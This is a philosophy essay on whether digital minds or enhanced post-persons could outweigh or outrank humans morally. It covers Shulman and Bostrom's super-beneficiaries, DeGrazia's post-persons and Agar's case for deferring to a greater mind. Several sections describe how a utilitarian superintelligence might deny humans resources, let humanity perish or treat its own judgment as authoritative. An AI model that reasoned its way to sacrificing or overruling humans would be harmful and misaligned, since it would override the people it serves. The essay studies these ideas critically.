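### Super-patients and Kagan's weighting

A being might also outweigh humans because its interests count for more, even when they are no stronger. Shulman and Bostrom call this a *super-patient*. They take the idea from Kagan, who thinks that how much an interest counts depends both on how strong it is and on the moral status of the being that has it. We can write his view as a formula:

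**moral weight = moral status × strength of interest**

Suppose there is enough medicine to relieve one headache. We can give a human with a headache a moral status of 1 and her interest in relieving it a strength of 10. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Moral status | Strength of interest | Moral weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Super-beneficiary | 1 | 50 | 50 |
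| Super-patient | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Both at once | 5 | 50 | 250 |

Both the super-beneficiary and the super-patient get the medicine before the human, the super-beneficiary because its headache is five times worse, and the super-patient because its headache, though no worse than the human's, counts five times as much.

Singer's principle rules out the super-patient's claim, because equally bad headaches must count equally, whatever the sufferer's intelligence, rationality or similar traits. But a human can't use the principle against the super-beneficiary, whose headache really is worse. We already accept giving priority to worse pain in hospitals, where the last dose of morphine should go to the patient in the most pain.

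Equal moral status may not protect humans from being outweighed, because two beings can have equal status and still differ in how much they stand to gain or lose, as Schwitzgebel explains in *Superhuman Moral Standing*. Some people think equality among humans shows that a super-beneficiary can't outweigh us, and Schwitzgebel notes that we don't usually say that people with intense joys and sorrows deserve more consideration than people who stay calm. But utilitarians give mice and humans equal standing in principle and still usually put humans first, because they think humans have richer experiences. A super-beneficiary could put itself first for the same reason.

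### All but one ten-thousandth

Shulman and Bostrom say that if super-beneficiaries already exist and everyone follows a simple form of utilitarianism, we should give the super-beneficiaries everything and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. Most people would take this as a good reason not to be a utilitarian.

Shulman and Bostrom warn that other people aren't safe either. Suppose a government pays every citizen the same basic income, and digital minds become citizens. As they multiply, the payment falls towards the cost of running a digital mind, which may be too little to feed a human. If the government instead counts everyone's benefit equally and seeks the most benefit per dollar, it will fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. In either case, humans could starve without anyone killing or robbing them. To prevent this, the government would have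 to favour humans or limit how fast digital minds reproduce.

Shulman and Bostrom's compromise relies on how much there might be to share. They compare three policies:

| | Share for humans | Share for super-beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 100% |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% |

To a utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare, C is about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom think that C may be at least 90% as good as A to an ordinary human, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. If they made it a billion times richer, 0.01% would be 100,000 times as much as everything humans own now, and few people would be dissatisfied with that. Before anyone knows who will be in charge, it seems sensible for both sides to give up some chance of getting everything in return for a better chance of C.

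Bostrom had already proposed something similar in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He worried that a machine that does whatever is morally right might fill the universe with *hedonium*, which he defines in *Science AMA series* as matter arranged in the best possible way for producing pleasure. Humans would probably die, since human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. Bostrom suggested keeping the Milky Way as a preserve for humans and animals and turning the other hundred billion galaxies into hedonium. He admitted that anyone who prefers this doesn't put morality above everything else, but thought they could still give it great weight.

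Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disagrees, arguing that choosing the preserve changes nothing outside the Milky Way, so what happens in other galaxies shouldn't affect how we judge the choice. Within the Milky Way, the choice might be between 10²⁴ beings who thrive and 10⁴⁵ who are even happier. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, choosing the smaller number would be worse than all the wrongs ever done on Earth combined. Haggstrom compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because more than seven billion people are still alive. He shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but doesn't think that someone who acts on it can claim to be giving morality great weight.

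### Why a maximiser would refuse

We can see the problem by working out the totals. Suppose we have a million units of resources, each of which produces 1 unit of welfare if it goes to a human and 1,000 if it goes to a super-beneficiary.

- Policy B produces 1,000,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000,000.
- Policy C produces 999,900 × 1,000 + 100 × 1 = 999,900,100.

C is more than 99.99% as good as B, as Shulman and Bostrom say, but its total is still 99,900 units lower, because humans gain 100 units of welfare and super-beneficiaries lose 100,000. A strict maximiser always chooses the larger total, so it would choose B even if the difference were a single unit. If a unit of resources produces *s* for super-beneficiaries and *h* for humans, every unit given to humans lowers the total by *s* − *h*, so the maximiser will refuse them a millionth of the resources for the same reason that it will refuse them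 half.

This assumes that *s* stays the same however much the super-beneficiaries already have. For humans, extra resources usually do less and less good. A second coat is less useful than the first. If the same were true of super-beneficiaries, the last few units might do more good for humans, and then even a maximiser would give those units to humans. But super-beneficiaries can copy themselves, so instead of giving one being a second coat, the maximiser could create another being that needs a first one. As long as it can keep doing this, *s* doesn't fall.

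Humans therefore need another premise, and rights are an obvious candidate. If humans have a right not to be killed, or to keep what they own, then nobody may take their lives or property just to increase the total. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories of rights allow us to give away our own possessions but not to redistribute other people's. But the capacity to suffer doesn't show that humans have such rights. Most people think cows can suffer and don't grant them any, so humans would need a separate argument for them. Even a right to keep what they have wouldn't entitle humans to 0.01% of the galaxies, which nobody owns yet.

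Another candidate is *priority to the worse off*. Many people think that a given benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Suppose that a gain counts in inverse proportion to the recipient's current welfare, and that a human has a welfare of 100 and a super-beneficiary has 100,000. A unit of resources would raise the human's welfare by 1, which counts as 1/100, or 0.01. If it would raise the super-beneficiary's welfare by 500, that counts as 0.005, so the human should get it. But if it would raise the super-beneficiary's welfare by 2,000, that counts as 0.02, so the super-beneficiary should get it.

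On this version, giving priority to the worse off protects the human only if the super-beneficiary's advantage in efficiency is smaller than its advantage in welfare. A version that gave the worse off more weight would protect her more. But humans won't always be worse off. Shulman and Bostrom describe digital minds whose owners delete them after a short time to make room for newer models. A mind that lives for a week when it could have lived for centuries might have a stronger claim than any human.

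*Moral uncertainty* may be more promising, because the greater mind only has to admit that utilitarianism might be wrong, not reject it. Suppose it divides its resources between moral theories according to how likely it thinks each is to be true. Humans would then get their 0.01% if it gave a probability of one in ten thousand to a theory on which everything should go to them. But if the greater mind instead multiplies what is at stake on each theory by the probability that the theory is true, a theory that puts enormous value on super-beneficiaries could outweigh the others even if it is unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that some approaches have this result, though they find it more plausible to set something aside for existing humans.

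This protection might also be temporary. Humans are uncertain about ethics partly because they aren't very good at it. A greater mind could eventually become confident enough to stop hedging, and humans couldn't tell whether it had discovered the truth or made a mistake.

Some philosophers would rather not create super-beneficiaries. Jan Narveson thought morality is about making people happy, not about creating more happy people. If so, we don't owe it to merely possible beings to create them, and we have a reason not to if they would harm those who already exist. This reason doesn't favour humans for being human. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of this principle would also give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. And once super-beneficiaries exist, their welfare counts as much as anyone's, so the principle no longer protects us.

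The same difference between before and after makes policy C hard to keep. Humans and utilitarians might sensibly agree to it in advance, but once the super-beneficiaries are in charge, they could do more good by breaking it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. They compare this with societies' support for groups that are expensive to look after, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

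They also ask whether it would be wrong to design a mind to consent. Many people would object to parents who genetically engineered their children to be obedient. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, and that there may be no natural default to leave alone. That might make the design permissible, but it wouldn't give the mind a reason to think that humans deserve their share, any more than a child's obedience shows that her parents are right. A greater mind that nobody had designed to consent would still need such a reason.

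### Counting minds that split and merge

So far, we have assumed that we can tell how many beings there are. With humans this is usually easy, but Schwitzgebel describes a *fission-fusion monster* that can split into a hundred copies and later merge back into one. Suppose it and a human have to share a cake equally. If it counts as one being, the human gets half. If it splits first and counts as a hundred, she gets 1/101, and the monster can merge again after the meal. But if we still count the split monster as one, each copy gets only 1/200 of the cake, even though each may be as hungry as she is.

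Schwitzgebel thinks there might be no definite answer to how many people the monster is. We might treat it as one person for some purposes and give it more weight for others, and he suggests this could amount to a partly superhuman moral standing. The monster could then outweigh a human without being a super-patient in Kagan's sense, because no single copy would have a higher status than the human.

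Voting is one case where a fair rule seems possible. Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if humans could copy themselves. We would probably change the constitution so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most copies, perhaps by making people share their votes with their copies. Since we would accept this rule for ourselves, we could apply it to digital minds without favouring our own kind. They make a similar point about reproduction. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would surely limit this, so we could limit the reproduction of digital minds too.

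A constitution can give a hundred copies of a mind one vote to share, but such a rule is harder to apply to pain, because each copy feels its own. If all hundred have a toothache, it seems wrong to relieve one human's toothache instead of theirs just because they were a single being yesterday. Limits on copying can prevent this situation, but we would still need to decide whom to help if it has already arisen.

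It might matter whether the copies are exactly alike. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. If it is the same person, perhaps two identical pleasures at the same time count as only one. A universe full of identical blissful minds would then be worth no more than a single such mind, and a maximiser would have a reason to want variety. Humans could provide it, but so could making each digital mind slightly different, which would probably take fewer resources than keeping humans.

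## DeGrazia's post-persons of 2145: is personhood the highest moral status?

A super-beneficiary outweighs humans because it gains more than they do. But a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others, even though five lives are a larger gain than one. Many philosophers would say this is because the patient is a *person*, a being that can reason, is aware of itself and can answer for what it does. If being a person is enough for the highest moral status, then a greater mind has the same status as a human and may not sacrifice her for the greater good, however much it would gain. In 2012, David DeGrazia tested this idea by imagining beings who might look at persons as persons look at animals.

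### A debate in 2145

In DeGrazia's story, careful genetic modification has produced a separate population of *post-persons*, beings so superior to ordinary persons that they might have a higher moral status. They typically learn ten to twelve languages because they keep a small child's gift for language all their lives. Their average memory would be prodigious among us. They easily notice how their genes, upbringing and surroundings influence their thinking, and they are embarrassed to have evolved from creatures so prone to superstition, prejudice and bad logic.

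Post-persons are also far better at being moral. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, and they judge as well in an emergency as when they have time to think. They give in to temptation so rarely that they regard anyone who does as having a psychological disorder. They don't despise ordinary persons, because they think that would be another group prejudice, but they tend to see themselves as different in kind.

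In 2145 they begin to argue about whether they also have a higher moral status. DeGrazia describes four positions:

| | Post-persons | Ordinary persons | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | Nearly inviolable | Others may sacrifice them for the greater good, but their interests count fully | Others may sacrifice them, and their interests count somewhat less |
| Position 2 | Nearly inviolable | Same status as animals | Same status as ordinary persons |
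| Position 3 | Nearly inviolable | Nearly inviolable | Lower status |
| Position 4 | Same status as all sentient beings | Same status as all sentient beings | Same status as all sentient beings |

Post-persons are only "nearly" inviolable because they accept that others may sacrifice them in some emergencies. For example, they agree that if a post-person is stuck in the only exit from a flooding cave, the others may kill her to get out, and she still agrees when it happens to her. Some who favour the first two positions think that ordinary persons gave themselves full moral status out of narcissism. Those who favour the fourth cite Bentham and Singer as ancient sages, though doing so is slightly unfashionable.

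DeGrazia is unsure who is right. But he is prepared to say that post-persons would be about as justified in ranking themselves above persons as persons are in ranking themselves above animals. The post-persons' claim is harder to dismiss than that of Nozick's visitors, because the visitors can't explain what makes them superior. We can understand what post-persons are better at, including the moral agency that humans often cite when they rank themselves above sheep.

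We might still doubt that the gap between post-persons and humans is as large as the one between humans and sheep. Some people already speak a dozen languages, and nobody thinks it is worse to kill them than to kill anyone else. A woman who has never broken a promise doesn't have a stronger right to life than a man who breaks one every week. Post-persons have many such advantages at once, so DeGrazia's comparison depends on whether the combination could raise their moral status even though no single advantage does.

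### Answering for reasons

DeGrazia was replying to Allen Buchanan, who in 2009 had defended the view, derived from Kant, that a being has full moral status if it can give others reasons for what it does and respond to the reasons they give. If I park across your drive, you can tell me you need to get out, and I can see that this is a reason to move. If I don't, you can blame me. As Gray explains in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (2020), Buchanan also accepts the *moral equality assumption*, on which all beings with enough of the right attributes to be persons have the same moral status. A greater mind might respond to reasons much better than I do, but on this assumption we would have the same moral status because I can respond to them too.

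Buchanan replied that DeGrazia's post-persons would be more admirable than we are but would not have a higher moral status. We already make this distinction among humans. A nurse who works through an epidemic deserves more admiration than a man who sells her patients fake medicine, but a surgeon may not kill him and use his organs to save her.

Buchanan also points out that once a being can respond to reasons, others must reason with it instead of manipulating it, may coerce it only under certain conditions, and can hold it responsible for what it does. He finds it hard to see how any increase in this capacity could have moral implications as important as these. This is probably his best argument. Even if a greater mind never misjudged a reason, humans would still be beings it could reason with.

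But two beings can answer to each other only if each can understand enough of the other's reasons, and a greater mind's reasons might be far beyond our understanding. Buchanan could reply that it would also have some reasons we could follow. If a dam were about to burst, for example, it could tell us to leave and expect us to listen. But if it had built the dam, it is less clear that we could hold it to account for choosing that site, because we might not understand why it did.

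### Is a dog a little accountable?

DeGrazia replies that accountability comes in degrees. We can expect a well-trained dog to come when called and not to bite friends of the family, and a small child not to hit other children. In his view, both are slightly accountable, although neither is a moral agent. He thinks a great enough difference in degree amounts to a difference in kind. If we rank the dog below us because it is so much less accountable, post-persons could rank us below them for the same reason.

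Buchanan denies that even the cleverest dogs are accountable in this sense, and the dog does seem a poor example. We can train a dog to stay off the sofa, but we can't explain to her that a guest is allergic, and she would learn a pointless rule just as well. The child is a better example. A three-year-old may understand that hitting hurts, but not why she should keep quiet about a surprise party. She responds to some reasons and misses others, and she didn't start responding to reasons on any particular day. A greater mind could describe human adults in the same way.

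Buchanan also presents DeGrazia with a dilemma. If every increase in accountability raises a being's status, there are indefinitely many levels, and existing people are presumably on different ones. If there is instead a second threshold above us, DeGrazia hasn't said where it is. But a threshold could exist even if we can't locate it, and Buchanan allows that the lower boundary of his own threshold may be fuzzy. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that post-persons are possible even though we couldn't describe the criteria for their higher status. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the claim that such beings could exist.

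### Getting rid of the levels

DeGrazia himself tentatively prefers Position 4, on which no sentient being has a higher moral status than any other. We could still treat beings differently if their interests differ. He considers a lifeboat with four people and a dog aboard, which will sink unless one of them goes overboard. Almost everyone, including people who campaign for animals, thinks it should be the dog. This could be because the dog loses less by dying than a person would, rather than because it has a lower moral status.

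DeGrazia sees one advantage of this position in its not ranking persons below post-persons. That would be good news for persons, but it is no evidence that the position is true, just as slave owners' welcoming a theory that entitled them to own slaves would have been no evidence for that theory.

Giving all sentient beings the same moral status may not save us in the lifeboat either. It rules out super-patients, whose status would be higher than ours, but not super-beneficiaries, who gain more from living. Suppose the lifeboat holds four post-persons and a human, and that post-persons live for centuries and get more out of each year. The human would then lose the least by dying, so the reasoning for throwing the dog overboard applies to her.

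DeGrazia does recognise one difference that might help humans. It is a serious matter to overrule a competent adult for her own good, but he sees no serious problem in keeping alcohol from his young daughter or dragging his dog to the vet. He thinks this is because adults have a developed capacity to make their own decisions, though this capacity needn't give them a higher moral status than children or dogs. Humans would still have it if greater minds existed. But a post-person might consider it poorly developed in us, judging by how we plan for retirement, for example.

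### Strong and weak thresholds

Gray describes Agar's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. Once a being has passed a *strong threshold*, neither improved nor new capacities can raise its moral status. After it passes a *weak threshold*, a large enough improvement can still raise its status.

Buchanan thinks persons are like heavyweights in boxing, who can gain any amount of weight without changing class because no class is above theirs. If the threshold is weak, persons may instead be like middleweights who have never met anyone heavier. A middleweight who gains a pound may stay in his class, but if he gains forty he will have to fight heavier men.

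Equality among existing humans is compatible with both kinds of threshold. If the threshold is strong, we are equals because we have all passed it and there is nothing above it. If it is weak, we could be equals because the differences between us are too small to move anyone up a class. So even if we are certain that a professor and a cleaner are equals, we can't infer from this which kind of threshold we have passed.

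Gray reports that the philosopher Stan Husi finds strong thresholds too implausible to take seriously, because they make capacities matter so much below the line and not at all above it. But in many cases, having more than enough brings no further benefit. A ladder that is too short won't get anyone onto the roof, while one twice as long as necessary is no better than one that just reaches. We accept this because we know what the ladder is for. Buchanan can similarly say that a being needs enough rationality to exchange reasons with others, and that having more doesn't raise its moral status.

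Agar argues for weak thresholds by extending a pattern. We would sacrifice rocks before animals and animals before persons, so perhaps we should sacrifice persons before post-persons. But three steps make a short pattern, and it might end with us, though that would be suspiciously convenient for us.

In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, Terrill (2021) tries to show that even people who accept a strong threshold should rank post-persons above us. If full moral status is the highest there is, and post-persons have a higher status than persons, then post-persons have full status and we have only part of it. This reasoning is valid, but Terrill defines post-persons as beings with a higher status than ours and assumes that they exist. Buchanan could agree that minds with vastly greater capacities might exist but deny that they would be post-persons in this sense.

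If Terrill's assumption is true, though, we would lose some of our protection against being sacrificed while post-persons kept theirs. Terrill suggests this could be a reason to strengthen the protection of beings with lower status. We might be wise to do this for animals while we are still the ones deciding.

### How many lives for one?

Inviolability need not be absolute, since it may be overridden when enough lives are at stake. McMahan (2009) argues in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* that it also comes in degrees, so more lives could need to be at stake to justify killing some beings than others.

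McMahan rejects absolute bans as arbitrary, using torture as an example. There must be some act that only just counts as torture and another that is almost as bad but doesn't count. If torture is absolutely forbidden, we may do the lesser act to prevent a catastrophe, but may not commit the torture even to prevent a far worse catastrophe.

He then imagines beings who exceed us psychologically by more than we exceed the highest animals. He calls them supra-persons, but we can keep calling them post-persons. Suppose we may kill one innocent person only if nothing else would save about 1,000 others from being murdered. McMahan thinks it might be permissible to kill the person to save somewhat fewer post-persons, perhaps 950 or 900. To justify killing a post-person, we might have to save 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

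We can see what is involved by building a small model. A post-person's life might count for more when we are deciding whom to save, and she might also have a stronger right not to be killed. We can give an ordinary person a value of 1 for each. For a post-person, we can set the weight of her life at 1.25 and the strength of her right at 2. These values are invented. A killing is then permissible if:

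**number of lives saved × weight of each life ≥ 1,000 × strength of the victim's right**

| Victim | Beings saved | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Persons | 1,000 |
| One person | Post-persons | 800 |
| One post-person | Persons | 2,000 |
| One post-person | Post-persons | 1,600 |

If these were the right values, humans would have little to fear from having a lower status. A post-person would not be permitted to kill one of us to save herself, or even her whole village. But if each post-person's life had a weight of 1,000, she would be permitted to kill a human to save one other post-person. Humans therefore have to worry about how much higher a post-person's status is, as well as whether it is higher at all.

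McMahan's figures don't help us decide this, because he chose them only for the sake of argument. He also observes that most people seem willing to sacrifice an animal for almost any human interest, including a slightly nicer meal. If, as in DeGrazia's comparison, post-persons have as much reason to rank themselves above us as we have to rank ourselves above animals, the difference might be far greater than that between 800 and 1,000.

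Our reactions to these cases are also hard to interpret because McMahan supposes that post-persons would live longer than us and be capable of greater well-being. We may be reacting to how much they would lose by dying rather than to a higher status. As DeGrazia notes, we usually think that a cheerless old man has as strong a right to life as a cheerful young one. To test whether we believe in a higher status, we can imagine a post-person with only a week left to live. It isn't obvious that killing her would be harder to justify than killing a healthy human.

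### What could raise a being above persons?

McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that having our capacities to a greater degree wouldn't raise a being's status. But post-persons might have capacities of a new kind. Our self-consciousness seems to have emerged as evolution improved and combined abilities that animals have, and something comparable could emerge from our abilities.

One of McMahan's examples is a strong kind of free will that many philosophers now think we lack. Many people have said that free will places humans above animals. If it turned out that post-persons have this kind and we don't, they would have what we thought made us superior. But if humans rank above animals without it, our status must come from something else, which we might share with post-persons.

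In McMahan's other example, post-persons can experience what someone else is feeling while thinking about it from their own point of view. A doctor with this ability would feel your toothache while deciding how to treat it. She might well act better than a doctor who can only imagine the pain. Buchanan could accept this and say that the first doctor would be more admirable.

McMahan admits that these speculations prove nothing, but he finds it suspicious that we put a single threshold just where it makes us the equals of post-persons and the superiors of every animal. He calls this view "too congenial to be true". His examples leave open whether a second threshold exists, what would take a being past it, and how much less protection those below it would have.

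Gray thinks the ranking should go the other way. He imagines future people with brain implants that let them choose their moods from a menu and turn down their pain. They would be less vulnerable than us, and since Gray thinks moral status depends on vulnerability, he concludes that they would rank below us. Humans might like this conclusion, but it would also seem to give Jo Cameron, who doesn't feel pain, a lower moral status than her neighbours. More plausibly, vulnerable people need more help, but their lives don't count for more.

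### A line that nobody can place

Buchanan's view also depends on persons being far above animals in moral status and equal to one another. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* rules out this combination because the exact position of the line between persons and animals is arbitrary.

The usual reply is that the line is vague, and that vague lines are acceptable. Nobody can say exactly how old people should be to vote, but three is clearly too young and thirty clearly old enough. The paper answers that a vague area has edges too, and that a being just inside it hardly differs from one just outside. We also tolerate vagueness more easily when little depends on it. A parent can tell a child to come in when it gets dark, but it would be alarming if a line that vague decided whether someone had a right not to be killed.

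A defender of the line could point out that water cools gradually and then freezes. The paper replies that water's structure explains why it freezes at zero degrees, but nothing comparable explains how much memory or foresight is enough to make someone a person.

It then ranks a mouse, a dolphin, a three-year-old child and an adult from lowest to highest capacity, and places the line between the dolphin and the child. The line's exact position is arbitrary, and the dolphin and the child are both close to it, so the child's interests should count for only a little more than the dolphin's. If the adult and the child are equals, the same is true of the adult's interests. We can put the adult far above the dolphin only by putting her far above the child too. Hardly anyone would accept that, so the paper concludes that we should give up our claim to superiority over animals.

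We could resist this by supposing that status rises steeply over a short stretch and then levels off, with the dolphin at the bottom of the slope and the three-year-old at the top. No single step would make a large difference, and the child would be the adult's equal. But we would have to explain why the slope is so steep there. Some humans, perhaps including many two-year-olds, would also be on the slope, and they would not be one another's equals.

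The paper's argument has mixed results for greater minds. If there were a second line above persons, its position would presumably be arbitrary too, so a being just past it could rank only a little above a being just short of it. That would be reassuring about slightly improved humans. But a vastly greater mind would be far past the line, and the paper allows large differences in status between beings that are far apart. If status instead stays level above the first line, the greater mind is our equal, but the dolphin is then nearly our equal as well.

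### Persons who feel nothing

Most of these views leave out the possibility that a greater mind might not be sentient. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a being could be our equal without feeling anything. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought someone counts as a full and equal member of society if she has two moral powers: a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good. The second means having some idea of what makes a life worthwhile and being able to pursue it.

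Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, so a machine without feelings could have both. They don't think any current AI system has both, or that the powers will appear unless someone designs a system to have them. But they think we would wrong such a machine by asking only whether it could suffer. They add that everyone agrees pigs are sentient, yet this agreement doesn't help pigs much.

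This gives humans an answer to a superintelligence that is like Chalmers's Vulcans. If it claimed to be a person because it had the two moral powers, it would have to admit that we are persons too, without having to decide what pain is like or whether pain matters. It couldn't claim to be more of a person because it was cleverer, since having the powers at an ordinary human level is enough to make someone an equal.

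A superintelligence might wonder why it should care about this kind of equality. Rawls described how citizens of a free society should treat one another when they disagree about religion and philosophy. A mind that didn't need our cooperation could agree that this is a good way for humans to run a country but see no reason to take part.

Even if it joined, equality might not mean the same rights. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar favour rethinking what persons owe one another instead of simply giving machines every human right, because machines would differ from us in what keeps them existing and why they cooperate. But a greater mind could also cite such differences. Gray reports Buchanan's worry that post-persons might exclude us from their institutions, much as bridge players may leave out people who can only play Go Fish. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* compares this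 to how we exclude children from politics and design institutions that some cognitively disabled adults can't understand. A human could therefore be inviolable, and in that sense the equal of any greater mind, but have no say in how it ran her city.

### Humans below the line

Some humans can't exchange reasons or form an idea of a worthwhile life. McMahan considers people who are conscious but whose mental capacities, and whose potential to develop them, are no greater than those of the most advanced animals. Most people think we may kill a chimpanzee if its organs would save a human adult, but hardly anyone thinks we may kill one of these people for their organs, even to save several others. McMahan believes nobody has satisfactorily explained how both judgements can be right.

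If full moral status depends on being able to answer for reasons, these people don't qualify, and neither do babies. We could include babies because they will develop the capacity later. But if potential counts, perhaps humans who could become post-persons already have that higher status. Terrill replies that a child normally grows into an adult, while a human would need new technology to become a post-person. We don't treat animals as persons just because a scientist might one day enhance them. This reply seems right, but it doesn't justify full moral status for someone who will never develop the capacity.

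Others have suggested that severely disabled people have a higher status because of their relationships with those who love and care for them. *The ethics of killing human/great-ape chimeras for their organs* raises two objections. A disabled person whom nobody cared for would have no such protection, and an ape that someone had raised would have as much as a disabled person in a similar relationship. Applied to a greater mind, the same argument would require it to spare only those of us it had become fond of.

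Rawls's two powers raise a similar problem. If someone must already have them to be a full member of society, newborns don't qualify. If it is enough that someone will acquire them later, newborns qualify, but people who will never acquire them don't.

Babies and severely disabled people do better on DeGrazia's preferred view, because they are sentient and so have the same moral status as everyone else. But they could still be at a disadvantage in the lifeboat. McMahan thinks a late-term fetus has only a weak interest in continuing to live, because it has so little psychological connection with the person it would become. A newborn isn't very different. A view based on vulnerability would protect both groups much better, since few people are more vulnerable. But it would have to explain why Jo Cameron matters less.

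McMahan points out that our view of post-persons may affect how we should view people with severe disabilities. If we would be the equals of post-persons despite the enormous gap between us, then gaps of that size don't rule out equality, and severely disabled people could be our equals too. But post-persons would then have no higher status than the most severely disabled humans, although the gap between those two groups would be more than twice as large. If even a gap that large makes no difference to status, we may wonder why a chimpanzee's limitations should give it a lower status than ours.

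We might try to avoid this by saying that all humans have full moral status simply because they are human. McMahan objects that most people accept the killing of embryos and fetuses for reasons that would not justify killing an adult, so they can't really believe that being human is enough. He adds that post-persons might differ from us enough to be a separate species. If species mattered in itself, they could have a higher status than ours for that reason alone, and it would be odd if their moral status depended on how biologists classified them.

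## Agar's argument for deference: should humans accept a greater mind's verdict on their status?

Allen Buchanan asked anyone who believes in a moral status above persons to say what would give a being that status. He found no convincing answer, and took this as a reason to doubt that such a status exists. Agar argues that we could not describe a higher status even if it existed. He also thinks we should accept the verdict of minds that can describe it, provided they are sincere.

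### Why we might be unable to describe it

Agar calls this the *inexpressibility problem*. He admits that we sometimes can't imagine a thing because it is impossible, such as a genius proving that the square root of 2 is a fraction. But he thinks our failure to imagine a higher moral status has another explanation. If moral status depends on a cognitive capacity, such as the ability to exchange reasons, then anyone who understood a higher form of reasoning would be able to do it, at least slowly and with mistakes, and so would have the higher status herself. Agar compares this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of proof in arithmetic. A student who understood the theorem could write out the main steps of the proof, rather than only repeat that arithmetic is incomplete.

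Beings of lower status might still notice the effects of their status. They might see that creatures like themselves suffer more often than others do, without understanding why anyone would think this was right.

But we can often describe an ability without having it. Any beginner can describe perfect chess as never turning a winning position into a draw or a drawn one into a loss. Agar accepts that we can imagine someone reading all twenty volumes of the Oxford English Dictionary in a few minutes. He needs a reason to think the abilities that raise moral status are harder to describe than that.

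Sparrow (2012), in *The Perils of Post-Persons*, finds post-persons fairly easy to describe. If they were telepathic or lived for hundreds of centuries, they would have interests that we lack, and these might place them above us. Rakić (2015), in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, suggests that a post-person would always do what she believed was right. He imagines grabbing the last seat on a bus in front of a pregnant woman, although he knows he shouldn't, which a post-person would never do.

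We can understand both descriptions. But Buchanan could say that these beings would be luckier or more admirable than us without having a higher status, as he said of DeGrazia's post-persons. We struggle to see why any ability we can describe would raise a being above persons. That might be because our minds are limited, or because no ability would do so.

### What sea turtles lack

Schwitzgebel offered a more radical version of this idea in 2026. Agar's post-persons have much more of our capacity for practical reason, whereas Schwitzgebel asks whether there might be beings with a morally important property that we lack altogether. A sea turtle can never understand cryptocurrency, and some things may be just as far beyond us. Perhaps sea turtles matter because they feel pleasure and pain, and humans matter more because they can also think about ethical norms and follow them. A future being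 might have both of these and an unknown property, which Schwitzgebel calls Z, that gives it a higher standing than ours. He can't say what Z is and claims only that he isn't sure such a property is impossible.

Someone who thinks only one thing grounds moral status can simply reject Z. If only pleasure and pain count, for example, then Z doesn't, whatever it is. Rejecting Z is harder for a pluralist, who thinks several things count. She already believes that sea turtles lack something important that they can't conceive of, so she would have to explain why the list of important things ends exactly where human abilities do.

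This is awkward because humans have a good reason to be pluralists. A human who relies on pain alone has few arguments to offer a mind that doubts whether pain matters. Recognising only one ground doesn't make humans safe either, since another being might have far more of it.

A pluralist might also be able to resist Z by treating the grounds of moral status as different ways to qualify for the same status. A library might similarly give the same card to anyone who lives, works or studies in the town, even someone who does all three. Z would then be one more way to qualify for the status we already have. But pluralists who rank humans above turtles don't usually treat the grounds like this. They think the turtle qualifies because it feels pain, and that humans rank higher because they have something more. If they count an extra ground in our favour, they can hardly refuse to count Z.

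### The case for a fourth level

These arguments show at most that a higher status could exist. As evidence that it does, Agar points to the way status rises from rocks to animals to persons. Powell writes in *The biomedical enhancement of moral status* that nearly everyone in this debate agrees that a dog would rise in status if we gave it a person's psychology. They disagree about whether a person could rise in the same way.

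Agar adds that practical reasoning can improve without limit. He thinks it is like mathematics, where there is always more to learn, and unlike English, which someone could in principle know perfectly because its speakers know only so many words and rules. Since there are three statuses in the small range of minds we have met, he thinks there are probably more in the endless range above us. He considers this evidence stronger than the evidence for intelligent life elsewhere in space, because he can point to three statuses, while astronomers know of only one planet with intelligent life.

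But an endless range needn't contain new kinds of things. Numbers can be negative, zero or positive, and however far we count, we never reach a fourth kind. The three statuses are also more controversial than the existence of life on Earth. A rock has no status, and DeGrazia tentatively denies that persons rank above animals.

### Deferring to better judges

Agar thinks we should ask what minds without our limits would conclude. The claim that 0.99 recurring equals 1 still seems absurd to him, but he believes it because people much better at mathematics than he is say so. He thinks we should treat a greater mind's view of moral status the same way.

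Agar borrows an account of moral truth from the philosopher Michael Smith to explain why such a mind would be a better judge of morality. On this account, a moral claim is true if ideal judges, people who reasoned perfectly and knew all the relevant facts, would agree to it. A cook who sees nothing wrong with boiling lobsters alive may change her mind when she learns that they can feel pain, and her new opinion is a better guide because it takes more into account. Agar admits that greater minds won't be ideal judges either. But they would know every morally relevant fact we know and more, so he thinks their conclusions are more likely than ours to match those of ideal judges.

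We can set out the whole argument like this:

1. If there is a moral status above persons, it depends on a cognitive capacity that humans lack.
2. Beings who lack a cognitive capacity can't properly describe it.
3. So our failure to describe a higher status is little evidence against it.
4. A moral claim is true if ideally rational and fully informed judges would agree to it.
5. A sincere greater mind is closer to this ideal than we are.
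6. So we should accept its verdict on whether it has a higher status than ours.
7. A greater mind would probably decide that it has.
8. So there probably is a higher status.

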